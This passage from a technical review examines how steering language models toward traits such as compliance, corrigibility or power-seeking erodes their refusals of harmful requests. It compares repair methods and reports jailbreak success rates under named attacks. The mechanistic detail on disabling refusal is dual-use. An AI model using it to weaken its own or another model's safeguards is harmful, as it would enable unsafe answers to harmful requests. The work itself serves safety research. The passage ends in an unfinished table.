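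Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if erasing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately meet this condition and still control refusal, although the ones they found later were weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than erasing the standard direction did, so they seem to affect refusal in partly separate ways.

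The repair extends easily to several refusal directions at right angles to each other, since the program can subtract the trait vector's overlap with each one. But it is hard to know whether all the refusal directions have been found. Wollschläger and colleagues used the standard direction to generate the example answers for their search, which may have limited what they found. They say they can't rule out other regions that control refusal. Each extra subtraction may also remove some of the trait.

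Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to switch refusal on and off reliably. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, and adding more brought little improvement. This seems to support the single-direction view, at least for these refusals.

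But they also found that different single directions could each switch refusal off. A repair therefore has to deal with every direction along which a trait vector might do so.

The evidence for distinct directions is stronger in Qwen2.5-3B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways. One gives the average difference when it extracts a single direction, and another, singular value decomposition, often gives a direction close to that average. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average first, so its main direction can be quite different. All three methods worked on Qwen2.5-3B, but principal component analysis did not give effective control on Llama-3.1-8B.

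Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to remove. When an instruction told the models to refuse everything, erasing the safety directions barely reduced their refusals. Erasing directions extracted from refusing and willing answers to harmless questions worked no better. On Llama, erasing even five of them was ineffective, and on Qwen it made the answers less coherent. Subtracting the standard refusal direction from a trait vector therefore can't be expected to protect refusals unrelated to safety, such as those an operator asks for in a system prompt.

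### A compliant persona at nearly a right angle to refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* seems to contain the clearest counterexample to the geometric account. The researchers made a vector for a "compliant" persona and added it at layer 20 with a coefficient of 3. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18, yet the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine was −0.28, the rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

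The researchers describe the directions as approximately orthogonal (at right angles) and argue that direct cancellation can't explain the loss. They propose that the model still works out that it should refuse, but that the compliant persona stops the refusal from reaching the output in the late layers. To test this, they steered the model and then removed everything along the persona direction from its activations, at one layer at a time. These are the results for Llama:

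| Condition | Refused | Unsafe answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
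| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The researchers emphasise the recovery to 96.8% at layer 20, but that is the layer where they had just added the vector. If u is the persona direction with length 1, adding αv and then removing everything along u gives

(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·u)u = h − (h·u)u

The coefficient α drops out because the procedure cancels the steering completely. It also removes whatever the activation already had along u. The 96.8% therefore shows that the model refuses without steering and doesn't need the persona direction at that layer to refuse. It provides very little evidence about how steering suppresses refusal.

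Removal at layer 18 failed, but the researchers added the vector at layer 20, so there was no added vector to remove at layer 18. They treat this failure as evidence that the effect belongs to a band of late layers. To test this, they would have to add the vector at other layers too.

The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the steered activation by then. Removing the persona direction there still brought refusals back to 85.9%, so most of the effect must still have depended on the activation's component along that direction. Removal at layer 24 restored only about half of the refusals, as one would expect if the effect had spread to other directions. On Qwen, removal at layer 22 brought refusals to 75.7%, slightly above the unsteered rate, and removal at layer 24 brought them to 38.3%.

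The random direction is a weak control for these results. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with the added vector, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control would remove a direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the persona direction does.

#### What the steered model wrote

After refusals fell to 1.6%, judges found 42.2% of the answers unsafe, and the researchers label the remaining 56.2% "degenerate", so the model complied less often than the low refusal rate suggests. A single attack score doesn't show this split. The average score from the StrongREJECT classifier was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the steered model look fairly safe, but Llama Guard classified 41.9% of the answers as unsafe.

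However, the "degenerate" category covers any answer that contains no standard refusal phrase and that neither classifier flags, so it can include harmless replies and unusually worded refusals as well as gibberish. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B had 25.9% of its answers in this category, and a quarter of its answers were unlikely to be gibberish. Both steered models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently.

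The judges' ratings conflict even more on another part of the argument. When the researchers added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona vector, Llama's refusal rate stayed at 2.6%. They conclude that the persona vector suppresses refusal in later layers. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of these answers as unsafe, but a GPT-4o judge scored them an average of 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information, below the unsteered model's 0.05. Until someone establishes what these answers contained, they are poor evidence about where refusal fails.

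#### What the compliant vector contains

The vector may also have less to do with personality than its name suggests. The researchers made it by contrasting instructions to give full, direct answers with instructions such as "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse." It therefore largely represents the difference between answering and refusing, much like Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector.

A vector built from a contrast between answering and refusing lies almost at a right angle to the standard refusal direction, which is built from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found a similar separation between directions from these two kinds of contrast. The experiment therefore fits the view that refusal has several directions at least as well as it fits the view that a persona blocks refusal.

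### What a low cosine shows

On Llama-3.1-8B, *Persona Non Grata* uses a cosine of about −0.17 to help explain why steering towards conscientiousness is dangerous, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* treats a cosine of −0.18 as too small to explain a loss of refusal. The overlap is well beyond chance, but it is a small part of the vector. The square of 0.18 is about 0.03, so removing the refusal direction removes about 3% of the vector's squared length.

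Whether that 3% matters depends on the vector's length and coefficient as well as the cosine, because the push along r is α‖v‖c. The compliant persona vector has a length of 4.9 on Llama at layer 20. If the researchers had added it at that length with their coefficient of 3, the push would have been 3 × 4.9 × −0.18, or about −2.6. *Persona Non Grata* reports that the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 7.7 apart at layer 24 of the same model, and closer together at earlier layers, so a push of −2.6 would cover at least a third of the distance at layer 20. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that direct cancellation could have contributed to the loss.

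A low cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction is weak evidence that steering will leave refusal intact. It means that the vector pushes weakly for its length along that one direction at one layer. A high coefficient may still make that push large, the vector may oppose refusal along other directions, and later layers may change its effect.

A strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is more useful, because within a single model it has predicted fairly well which vectors do the most harm. *Persona Non Grata* recommends it as a model-specific screen before safety testing. A developer with twenty candidate vectors could use it to decide which to test first or discard, but would still have to measure attack success for every vector that passes, including any whose cosine is exactly zero because the refusal direction was removed.

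## Optimising trait and safety together in one loss

Joint optimisation searches for a new vector that acts like the trait vector on harmless prompts and has as little effect as possible on harmful ones. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the two errors. Unlike subtracting a refusal direction from the trait vector, this doesn't require the developer to know the relevant directions in advance. Kavin Aravindan and colleagues published a method of this kind, OPIUM, in July 2026. In their tests it undid most of the safety loss from steering, but when another group tried it on two Gemma models, most of the loss remained.

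### How OPIUM changes the vector

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the vector changes. To repair a trait vector, OPIUM uses 32 harmless prompts on which the trait should show and 32 harmful prompts:

1. Add the original trait vector a at its usual layer, run the model on the harmless prompts, and record the residual stream at a later layer, at the last token of each prompt.
2. Run the unsteered model on the harmful prompts and record the residual stream at the same place.
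3. Start the search at v = a. Run the model with v on both sets of prompts and measure how far its activations are from the recorded ones.
4. Adjust v slightly to reduce the loss, rescale it to the length of a, and repeat from step 3.

For a harmless prompt p and a harmful prompt q, the loss is

L(v) = ‖z_v(p) − z_a(p)‖² + λ‖z_v(q) − z_0(q)‖²

Here z is the activation at the later layer, and its subscript is the vector added earlier (0 means no vector). The weight λ sets how much the safety term counts relative to the trait term.

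Without the rescaling, the program could reduce the safety term by shrinking v, which would also weaken the trait. With the length fixed, OPIUM can improve on the original vector only because the layers between the two points react more strongly to some directions than to others. If those layers carried v forward unchanged, the safety term would be the same for every vector of that length, and the original vector would have the lowest loss. The result therefore depends on which later layer the program compares.

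The safety term penalises any difference from the unsteered model on harmful prompts, whether or not the difference affects refusal. A model steered to be cheerful is therefore penalised even for refusing cheerfully. A model that matched the unsteered one perfectly would also reproduce its failures to refuse.

### Separable and entangled traits

A linear example shows when this kind of search can work. Let the trait vector be (4, −3), and suppose that only the second coordinate affects safety. Leaving out the rescaling, the loss for a candidate (v₁, v₂) is

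L = (v₁ − 4)² + w(v₂ + 3)² + λv₂²

where w says how much the trait depends on the second coordinate. The best choice is v₁ = 4 and v₂ = −3w/(w + λ).

| Trait's dependence w | Weight λ | Best vector | Trait error | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | (4, −3) | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | (4, −1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 9 | (4, −0.3) | 7.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 1 | (4, −0.12) | 0.33 | 0.01 |

When both coordinates matter equally to the trait (w = 1), the trait is entangled with safety. Every gain in safety weakens the trait, and λ only sets by how much. When the trait hardly depends on the second coordinate (w = 0.04), it is separable from safety, and even λ = 1 removes nearly all the harm while weakening the trait only slightly.

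Rescaling brings back a little of the harm. Stretching (4, −0.3) to the original length of 5 gives about (4.99, −0.37).

Real traits can be entangled with safety because of what they mean. Aravindan and colleagues tested corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or modification. In one sample exchange, the model is told that it will become a medical diagnosis system that gives confident diagnoses and refers fewer people to professionals, and the user asks whether it authorises the change. The unsteered model declines to diagnose anyone. Steered towards corrigibility, it is ready to provide diagnoses, but adds that it cannot replace a doctor. Accepting this modification means giving up some caution, and choosing a value of λ cannot determine whether the developer wants corrigibility or caution.

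How far a trait can be separated from safety depends partly on which requests the developer wants it to affect. The compliant persona in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* looks like an extreme case, since its trait is a willingness to answer, but even that trait may only need to show on harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector raised attack success on plain requests far less when half of its data paired harmful instructions with refusals. OPIUM doesn't require the trait to show on harmful requests either, since its trait prompts are all harmless.

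### What the weight controls

Suppose the developer in the linear example can tolerate a second coordinate of at most 0.3 in size. If w = 1, meeting that limit takes λ = 9, but if w = 0.04, it takes only λ = 0.36. The safety requirement is the same in both cases, and the developer doesn't know w.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the use of weighted sums across deep learning. A weight sets how much one error counts relative to another but not what level either must reach, so finding a suitable value takes trial and error. In their example, searching for the weight that would leave a network with half its parameters took seven training runs.

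The compute needed to search for a suitable weight is a fairly weak objection to OPIUM, which optimises one vector on 64 prompts and runs on a single graphics card. But a weight that suits one vector may not suit another, so the search may have to be repeated. Li and Kasneci, whose method has three losses, point out that fixed weights would mean tuning two numbers by hand for each vector and coefficient.

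A more serious problem is that no weight may give the solution the developer wants. Ramirez and colleagues prove this for a small example that translates easily to steering. Let x run from 0 to 90 degrees, with a trait error of cos x and a safety error of sin x, and suppose the developer allows a safety error of at most 0.6. The best permitted solution then has a safety error of 0.6 and a trait error of 0.8. With both weights at 1, these errors add up to 1.4. At either end of the range, one error is 0 and the other is 1, so the sum is only 1, and minimising it leads to one of the ends. Lowering the safety weight below 1 gives a safety error of 1, and raising it above 1 gives a trait error of 1, so no weight leads to the best permitted solution.

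This can't happen in the earlier linear example, where the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and some λ reaches every efficient compromise. But a language model's response to a steering vector isn't linear, so OPIUM users have no such assurance. A low value of the loss doesn't guarantee any particular attack success rate either. Whatever guarantee the method supports has to come from measuring the repaired model. (Methods that adapt the weights during the search let a developer state limits on some of the losses, which deals with part of this problem.)

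### OPIUM's results on two traits

Aravindan and colleagues tested vectors for corrigibility and for having no survival instinct, meaning no objection to shutdown, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured safety on plain requests from HarmBench and the trait on multiple-choice questions. The corrigibility vector raised Qwen's attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. These are the results after repair with λ = 15, for different choices of the later layer:

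| Trait and model | Unsteered attack success | Layer compared | Attack success after repair | Trait score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 22 | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| | | 24 | 26.6% | 68.7% |
| | | 26 | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| | | Final output | 34.1% | 70.7% |
| Corrigibility, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 17 | 18.8% | 89.5% |
| | | 19 | 16.9% | 89.0% |
| | | 21 | 19.7% | 86.0% |
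| No survival instinct, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 19 | 22.5% | 64.7% |
| | | 21 | 21.9% | 64.3% |
| | | 23 | 23.7% | 64.5% |
| | | Final output | 17.2% | 68.8% |

On Qwen, every choice of layer removed at least two thirds of the increase. It's less clear whether the repaired model is as safe as the unsteered one, because with about 320 requests, a rate near 29% has a sampling error of about 5 points either way. The repaired model's rates of 26.6% and 32.2% are both compatible with no change from the unsteered model's 28.7%.

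On Llama, the model was clearly safer with the repaired corrigibility vector than without steering. This is slightly odd, because the loss rewards matching the unsteered model and gives no credit for being safer than it. The match must have been imperfect in a way that happened to produce fewer unsafe answers. A developer who sees this should check that the model hasn't also started refusing harmless requests.

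These figures don't support any rule for choosing the layer. Aravindan and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers work best for Qwen and later ones for Llama, and they recommend using a small validation set to choose. But for corrigibility on Llama, the middle of the three layers gave the lowest attack success. The evidence for later layers on Llama comes from the final output, which they compared for only one trait.

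Raising the weight λ did not consistently lower attack success. For the survival-instinct vector on Llama, compared at the final output, attack success was 21.2% at λ = 1, 15.9% at 10, 18.1% at 20 and 17.8% at 25. For corrigibility on Qwen, raising λ from 10 to 25 increased attack success from 33.1% to 34.7%. The increase is only about five requests, but the linear example predicts a fall. One likely reason is that the loss measures distances between activations before the model has written anything, whereas attack success depends on the whole answer.

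The trait score stayed between 68.8% and 68.9% on Llama for every λ, which Aravindan and colleagues take as confirmation that the safety term doesn't weaken the trait. In the linear example, this suggests that w is small. It could also mean that the multiple-choice test isn't sensitive enough to detect the weakening. Li and Kasneci use such tests only as a sanity check, because they measure which answer a model favours, not how it writes. When they repaired vectors for Qwen2.5-14B with their own method, the trait's multiple-choice scores didn't fall, but its effect on written answers dropped to about 75% of the original.

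A larger gap is that Aravindan and colleagues tested only plain requests. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, a corrigibility vector with a coefficient of 1 raised attack success against Qwen2.5-7B by 1 point on plain requests and by 24.6 points under a simple published attack. Aravindan and colleagues used a coefficient of 4 on Qwen, which is presumably why they saw damage on plain requests at all. A repair that removes that damage may still leave the model much weaker under attack, and the optimisation could not learn from attacks because their harmful prompts contained none. They also report a single run per vector, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the 64 prompts they used.

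#### Repairing a refusal vector

Aravindan and colleagues also used this method to try to stop a refusal vector from making the model refuse harmless requests. They swapped the targets, so that the model should behave like the refusal-steered model on harmful prompts and like the unsteered one on harmless prompts. They optimised on 80 prompts of each kind, then tested on 318 harmless prompts from FalseReject, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse wrongly, and 320 harmful ones from HarmBench.

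They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than with either the original refusal vector or directional ablation. The weight here was 0.5 instead of 15, but it multiplied the term for harmless prompts, so comparing the two weights doesn't show which experiment emphasised safety more.

### A second test, on Gemma

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, tried OPIUM on three models. They also used a joint loss to optimise part of the model itself, so that ordinary steering vectors would do less damage.

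Their method replaces one component of one layer, the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. The replacement is a transcoder, a much wider network in which few units are active at a time. The hope is that the trait and safety will depend on different units. During training, the researchers steer the transcoder with a temporary vector and minimise the sum of three losses:

- With steering on, the model should choose the answers that show the trait.
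- With steering on, its output on harmful requests should match the original model's.
- With steering off, its output should match the original model's on all kinds of text.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and compute an ordinary steering vector inside it. All three losses have a weight of 1. This avoided a search over weights, but it isn't a neutral choice because the losses measure different things.

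Yu and colleagues steered towards corrigibility and tested 1,073 plain harmful requests from three benchmarks that they had kept out of training. Each cell gives attack success, then the trait score, which is the average probability of the corrigible answer to a multiple-choice question:

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no steering | 11.4% / 77.1% | 17.2% / 76.7% | 10.9% / 73.2% |
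| Original model, ordinary vector | 45.9% / 80.3% | 25.8% / 83.2% | 32.8% / 81.5% |
| Original model, OPIUM | 38.9% / 80.7% | 17.4% / 80.8% | 26.3% / 81.4% |
| Transcoder, no steering | 10.9% / 78.5% | 16.3% / 79.3% | 11.1% / 78.2% |
| Transcoder, ordinary vector | 14.5% / 79.5% | 14.4% / 82.2% | 12.3% / 84.1% |

On Llama, OPIUM removed nearly all of the added risk, as it had in Aravindan and colleagues' tests, but it also cut the trait gain from 6.4 points to 4.0. On the Gemma models, it kept essentially all of the trait gain but removed only 20% and 29% of the added risk. These results are roughly what one would expect if the safety term had counted for a lot on Llama and little on Gemma. Weighting that term differently might have helped, or corrigibility may be more entangled with safety in Gemma.

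Unfamiliar requests don't explain the failure, because Yu and colleagues trained and tested OPIUM on different harmful requests from the same benchmark, SALAD-Bench. OPIUM lowered the attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B only from 32.2% to 30.0%, compared with 4.6% without steering. However, OPIUM was a rival to their own method, so they may have spent less effort tuning it.

The transcoder did far better on Gemma, which suggests that trait and safety can become more separable when the layer that receives the vector changes too. However, almost half of the trait gain on Gemma-3-12B came from installing the transcoder, which raised the corrigibility score from 73.2% to 78.2% with no vector added. Turning the steering off therefore doesn't restore exactly the original model. The approach also requires training a large component, 65,536 units wide for the Gemma models, whereas OPIUM changes a single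 vector.

### Other joint losses and the missing personality test

Weighted sums of losses were used to find steering directions before OPIUM. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions by minimising three weighted losses, one of which penalised changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts. By adjusting that loss's weight, they could accept a weaker effect in return for fewer side effects.

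*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) describes a joint loss for several attributes. Each attribute has its own vector and a gate that sets how strongly the vector is applied to a given activation. One penalty favours leaving most vectors unused, and another favours vectors at right angles to each other. The second penalty is deliberately soft, so related attributes can share some direction if that improves the overall result.

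Feng and colleagues suggested jointly optimising personality and alignment in February 2026, after measuring how Big Five vectors affected safety. Neither OPIUM's tests nor Yu and colleagues' included a Big Five trait, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Success with corrigibility is weak evidence that the method would work for conscientiousness or agreeableness. Even the Big Five vectors differ greatly from each other, so each trait could be entangled with safety to a different degree. *Persona Non Grata* reports an average cosine of about 0.09 between them on Llama-3.1-8B. An obvious first test would be the conscientious and agreeable profile, which gave 81.8% attack success on that model.

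## Optimising safety under limits on trait loss and false refusals

Like the refusal repair, constrained ablation subtracts one direction from a trait vector, but it learns which direction to subtract. A developer sets limits on how much the trait may change and how much false refusals may rise, and the method searches for the direction that best restores refusals of harmful requests within those limits. Li and Kasneci published it in August 2026 as CAST, a name it shares with an unrelated method, conditional activation steering.

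In tests on three models, constrained ablation brought attack success back to about the unsteered rate or lower while keeping most of the trait. The proposed explanation, that the harm comes from a separable part of the vector, has weaker support than these results.

The formula for the repaired vector v* is the same as in the plain repair, including the rescaling, except that a learned unit direction r̂ replaces the refusal direction r.

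### Three losses

The program scores each candidate v* by comparing next-token probabilities, whereas OPIUM compares activations. The program's scores therefore reflect how later layers process the vector, including the interactions that Wollschläger and colleagues found between orthogonal directions.

The safety loss uses 1,844 harmful requests, either plain or combined with one of three published attack templates. The unsteered model writes the first four tokens of its answer to each. At each of these positions, the program looks at a short list R of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "not". If p is the unsteered model's probability for a token and q is the steered model's, the divergence is

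D_R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)), summed over the tokens s in R

and the safety loss is its average over positions and requests. Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.9 and steering lowers this to 0.5. The contribution is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.53. If steering raises the probability to 0.95, the contribution is −0.05. A fall costs much more than a rise earns, but the loss can drop below zero, so the search may leave the model refusing more often than it did without steering.

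Li and Kasneci scored a few tokens instead of whole answers for two reasons. A judge's verdict on a finished answer has no gradient, so the program couldn't use it to adjust r̂. Comparing all tokens would penalise changes of tone that may be part of the trait. The short list of tokens avoids most of this penalty, but a refusal that opens with "Oh dear" instead of "I" still adds to the loss.

Independent evidence suggests that the first tokens matter most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training changes the first few tokens of Llama and Gemma models' answers far more than later ones, and that even a model without safety training looks safe if its answer starts with a refusal. Four tokens may still be too few. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that refusals typically contain their first refusal token within the first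 20 tokens, so the loss can miss a refusal that begins with a sentence of sympathy. It can also miss a model that starts to refuse and then complies. Li and Kasneci's final tests would catch this because they judge whole answers.

The trait loss uses 800 or 900 prompts per trait. The model steered with the original vector writes 16 tokens, and the program compares the full next-token distributions under v* and v:

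L_effect = average of KL(p_v* ‖ p_v)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Li and Kasneci allowed a KL of up to 0.003 on the Qwen models and 0.005 on Llama. These limits are strict, since a KL of 0.003 allows the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to shift by only about 4 percentage points.

The false-refusal loss applies D_R to 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, with the two models swapped so that extra refusals raise the loss. The loss is needed because refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together, as Joad and colleagues saw at every steering strength they tried. Li and Kasneci cap the average loss at zero, so fewer refusals of some harmless requests can offset more refusals of others.

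### How the limits set the weights

The program minimises the safety loss subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_frr ≤ ε_f, where L_frr is the false-refusal loss and ε_e and ε_f are the limits. It does this through a weighted sum:

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_frr − ε_f)

The weights λ_e and λ_f are Lagrange multipliers. Unlike fixed weights, they change during the search: the program raises a weight while the search exceeds its limit and lowers it while the search stays within it. Each round goes as follows:

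1. Compute v* from the current r̂, apply it with a small positive and a small negative coefficient, and measure the three losses on a batch of prompts.
2. Change r̂ slightly to reduce the weighted sum, then rescale it to length 1. This is the primal update.
3. Replace λ_e with λ_e + η(L_effect − ε_e), or with zero if that is negative, where η is a step size. Do the same for λ_f. This is the dual update.

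For Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e starts at 0.4, η is 0.25 and ε_e is 0.003. If the trait loss in the first round were 0.043, the new multiplier would be

0.4 + 0.25 × (0.043 − 0.003) = 0.41

A trait loss of 0.001 in the next round would lower λ_e to 0.4095. Because the trait loss can't be negative, λ_e can fall by at most 0.25 × 0.003 = 0.00075 per round, so it would take more than 500 rounds to fall from 0.4 to zero. The starting value therefore matters a lot. Li and Kasneci tuned the starting values and the step size separately for each model, so the method still requires tuning.

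#### Why the limits hold only approximately

Because the problem isn't convex, adjusting the weights doesn't fully solve the difficulty that Ramirez and colleagues found with fixed weights. In their example with errors of cos x and sin x, a safety weight of 0.75 makes the weighted sum level at the best permitted solution, but that point is a peak, so a program that starts nearby and moves downhill will move away from it.

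The updates can fail to settle even on a very simple problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a case where one variable is updated to maximise the product of the two and the other to minimise it. When each variable is a single number and the step size is 0.1, the pair circles the solution and moves about 64% further from it in 100 steps. The average over all steps can still converge, but constrained ablation returns the last direction rather than the average. To fix this, Li, Ju and Shroff base each update on a prediction of the next gradient. They developed the method for training whole models, but it could perhaps stabilise a search for vectors too.

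Theorems for nonconvex problems require stronger conditions than this loop provides. The algorithm in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) uses the same dual update, but it nearly minimises the weighted sum before each update, whereas constrained ablation takes a single minimisation step. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) bounds how far the result can be from the limits and from the best value, under assumptions about the problem that include its curvature. Li and Kasneci claim no such bound.

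Their training runs settled. On Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three traits, the false-refusal loss began above its limit and fell over the first 150 steps as λ_f rose. The trait loss started well within its limit, climbed as optimisation weakened the trait to improve safety, and levelled off near the limit. The safety loss ended below zero.

### What removing one direction can do

Removing a direction can change a vector a lot. The plain repair turned the example vector (4, −3) into (5, 0), which has no push along the refusal direction (0, 1). Removing r̂ = (−0.6, 0.8) instead leaves (1.12, 0.84), and rescaling that to the original length gives (4, 3), so the original push of 3 against refusal becomes an equal push towards it.

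Removing one direction from v and rescaling can produce any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees from v. To reach such a vector w, the removed direction must be perpendicular to w and lie in the plane containing v and w. The method therefore searches half of all possible directions, and the trait limit is the main constraint keeping the result close to v. The search also starts close to v, because a random r̂ is almost perpendicular to v and removing it barely changes v.

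This helps to explain why removing more directions brought no clear benefit. Li and Kasneci compared one, two, four and eight directions for the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, with the trait graded from 0 to 10:

| Directions removed | Attack success (points) | Trait score | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vector) | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
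| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing one direction can produce any vector that removing eight and rescaling can, so the differences in the table must come from how well each search went, or from noise. They aren't evidence of how many directions carry the harm. Li and Kasneci suggest instead that the extra directions overlap with the trait. For a vector that makes answers shorter, removing one direction again did slightly better than removing two, four or eight.

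Wang and colleagues erased directions from the model's activations, so their experiments are more informative about the number of directions. Erasing each additional direction removes something that erasing the others does not.

### Attack success on three models

Li and Kasneci steered towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness with a coefficient of 1. They tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, plain and under six attacks. Each cell gives the mean attack success over all traits and attacks, then the worst single combination:

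| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

Constrained ablation removed more than 90% of the added risk on Llama and brought risk below its original level on the Qwen models. Removing the standard refusal direction reduced the added risk much less, and did not change the worst case on Llama.

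Part of the advantage may come from the training data. Constrained ablation learned from harmful requests that included attacks, while the standard refusal direction comes from plain requests. Three of the six attacks in the test were the templates from training. The other three, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, are automated attacks that the search had never encountered. These are the changes in attack success they produced relative to the unsteered model, with the original vector and then the repaired one:

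| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.9 → +0.7 | +12.4 → +1.9 |
| AutoDAN | +16.2 → −19.2 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +14.3 → +0.1 |
| PAIR | +5.5 → +1.4 | +8.0 → +2.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

The repair isn't specific to the wording of the templates. It was least complete against PAIR, where it still removed about three quarters of the increase.

#### Stronger steering

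Training used coefficients of ±0.5, or ±0.25 on Qwen2.5-14B, and the tests went up to ±1.5. Averaged over the three traits, the repaired vectors raised attack success by at most 4.6 points at any coefficient and under any attack. Li and Kasneci present this as a bound, but it does not hold for each trait separately. At a coefficient of 1.5, the repaired corrigibility vector on Llama raised attack success by 7.1 points on plain requests and by 12.5 under prefix injection, the latter almost three times the bound. The original vector had raised it by 43.7 and 47.2 points, so the repair still removed most of the increase.

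On Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vectors lowered average attack success by about 9 points when added and by about 15 when subtracted. A push along one fixed refusal direction can't explain both results, because subtracting the vector reverses the push. Training favours vectors that work with both signs, because it applies each candidate both ways and penalises a fall in refusal more than it rewards a rise. But it's unclear how the vectors do this. They may strengthen refusal in some nonlinear way or disrupt the attacks. On plain requests, where there is no attack to disrupt, they changed attack success by less than half a point, though the unsteered rate of 2.4% left little room to improve. A test with random vectors of the same length would help to separate these possibilities.

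### How much of the trait survives

To measure the trait, Li and Kasneci had GPT-4o grade written answers from 0 to 10. They then divided the change in score under the repaired vector by the change under the original. The ratio averaged 105% on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B it was 88% overall but about 75% for positive coefficients, which a developer would use to add a trait.

The smaller training coefficient may be part of the reason. The trait limit applies at the coefficient used in training, and for small changes this kind of divergence grows with roughly the square of the coefficient. Raising the coefficient to 1 therefore multiplies the divergence by about 4 on the 7-billion model, which was trained at 0.5, and by about 16 on the 14-billion model, which was trained at 0.25. At a coefficient of 1, the same limit of 0.003 is about four times looser on the larger model.

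Li and Kasneci also varied the limit directly, for the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Trait limit ε_e | Change in attack success (points) | Change in trait score | Share of trait kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 | 100% |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 | 93% |
| 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 | 60% |
| 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 | 40% |

The strictest limit removed all the added risk with a 7% loss of the trait. Loosening it tenfold removed more than half of the trait and lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points. This is a poor trade-off, but it occurs whenever the limit allows, because the method's objective is to minimise the safety loss. A developer who only wants to return to the unsteered model's level of risk could instead minimise the trait loss and set a limit on the safety loss.

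False refusals stayed low. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, no repaired vector raised the rate more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model's at coefficients of 1 and −1. After the repair, the self-awareness vector with a negative coefficient still made Llama refuse when a user asked for the easiest way to "sever" their employment with a company. Models had about the same general ability with the repaired vectors as with the original ones, so the repair doesn't restore the ability lost to steering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama lost between 5.6 and 6.8 points with the original vectors and between 6.2 and 7.2 with the repaired ones.

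### What happens without the limits

Li and Kasneci dropped the limits one at a time and then together, for the corrigibility vector on Llama at a coefficient of 1. These are changes from the unsteered model:

| Condition | Attack success (points) | Trait score | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
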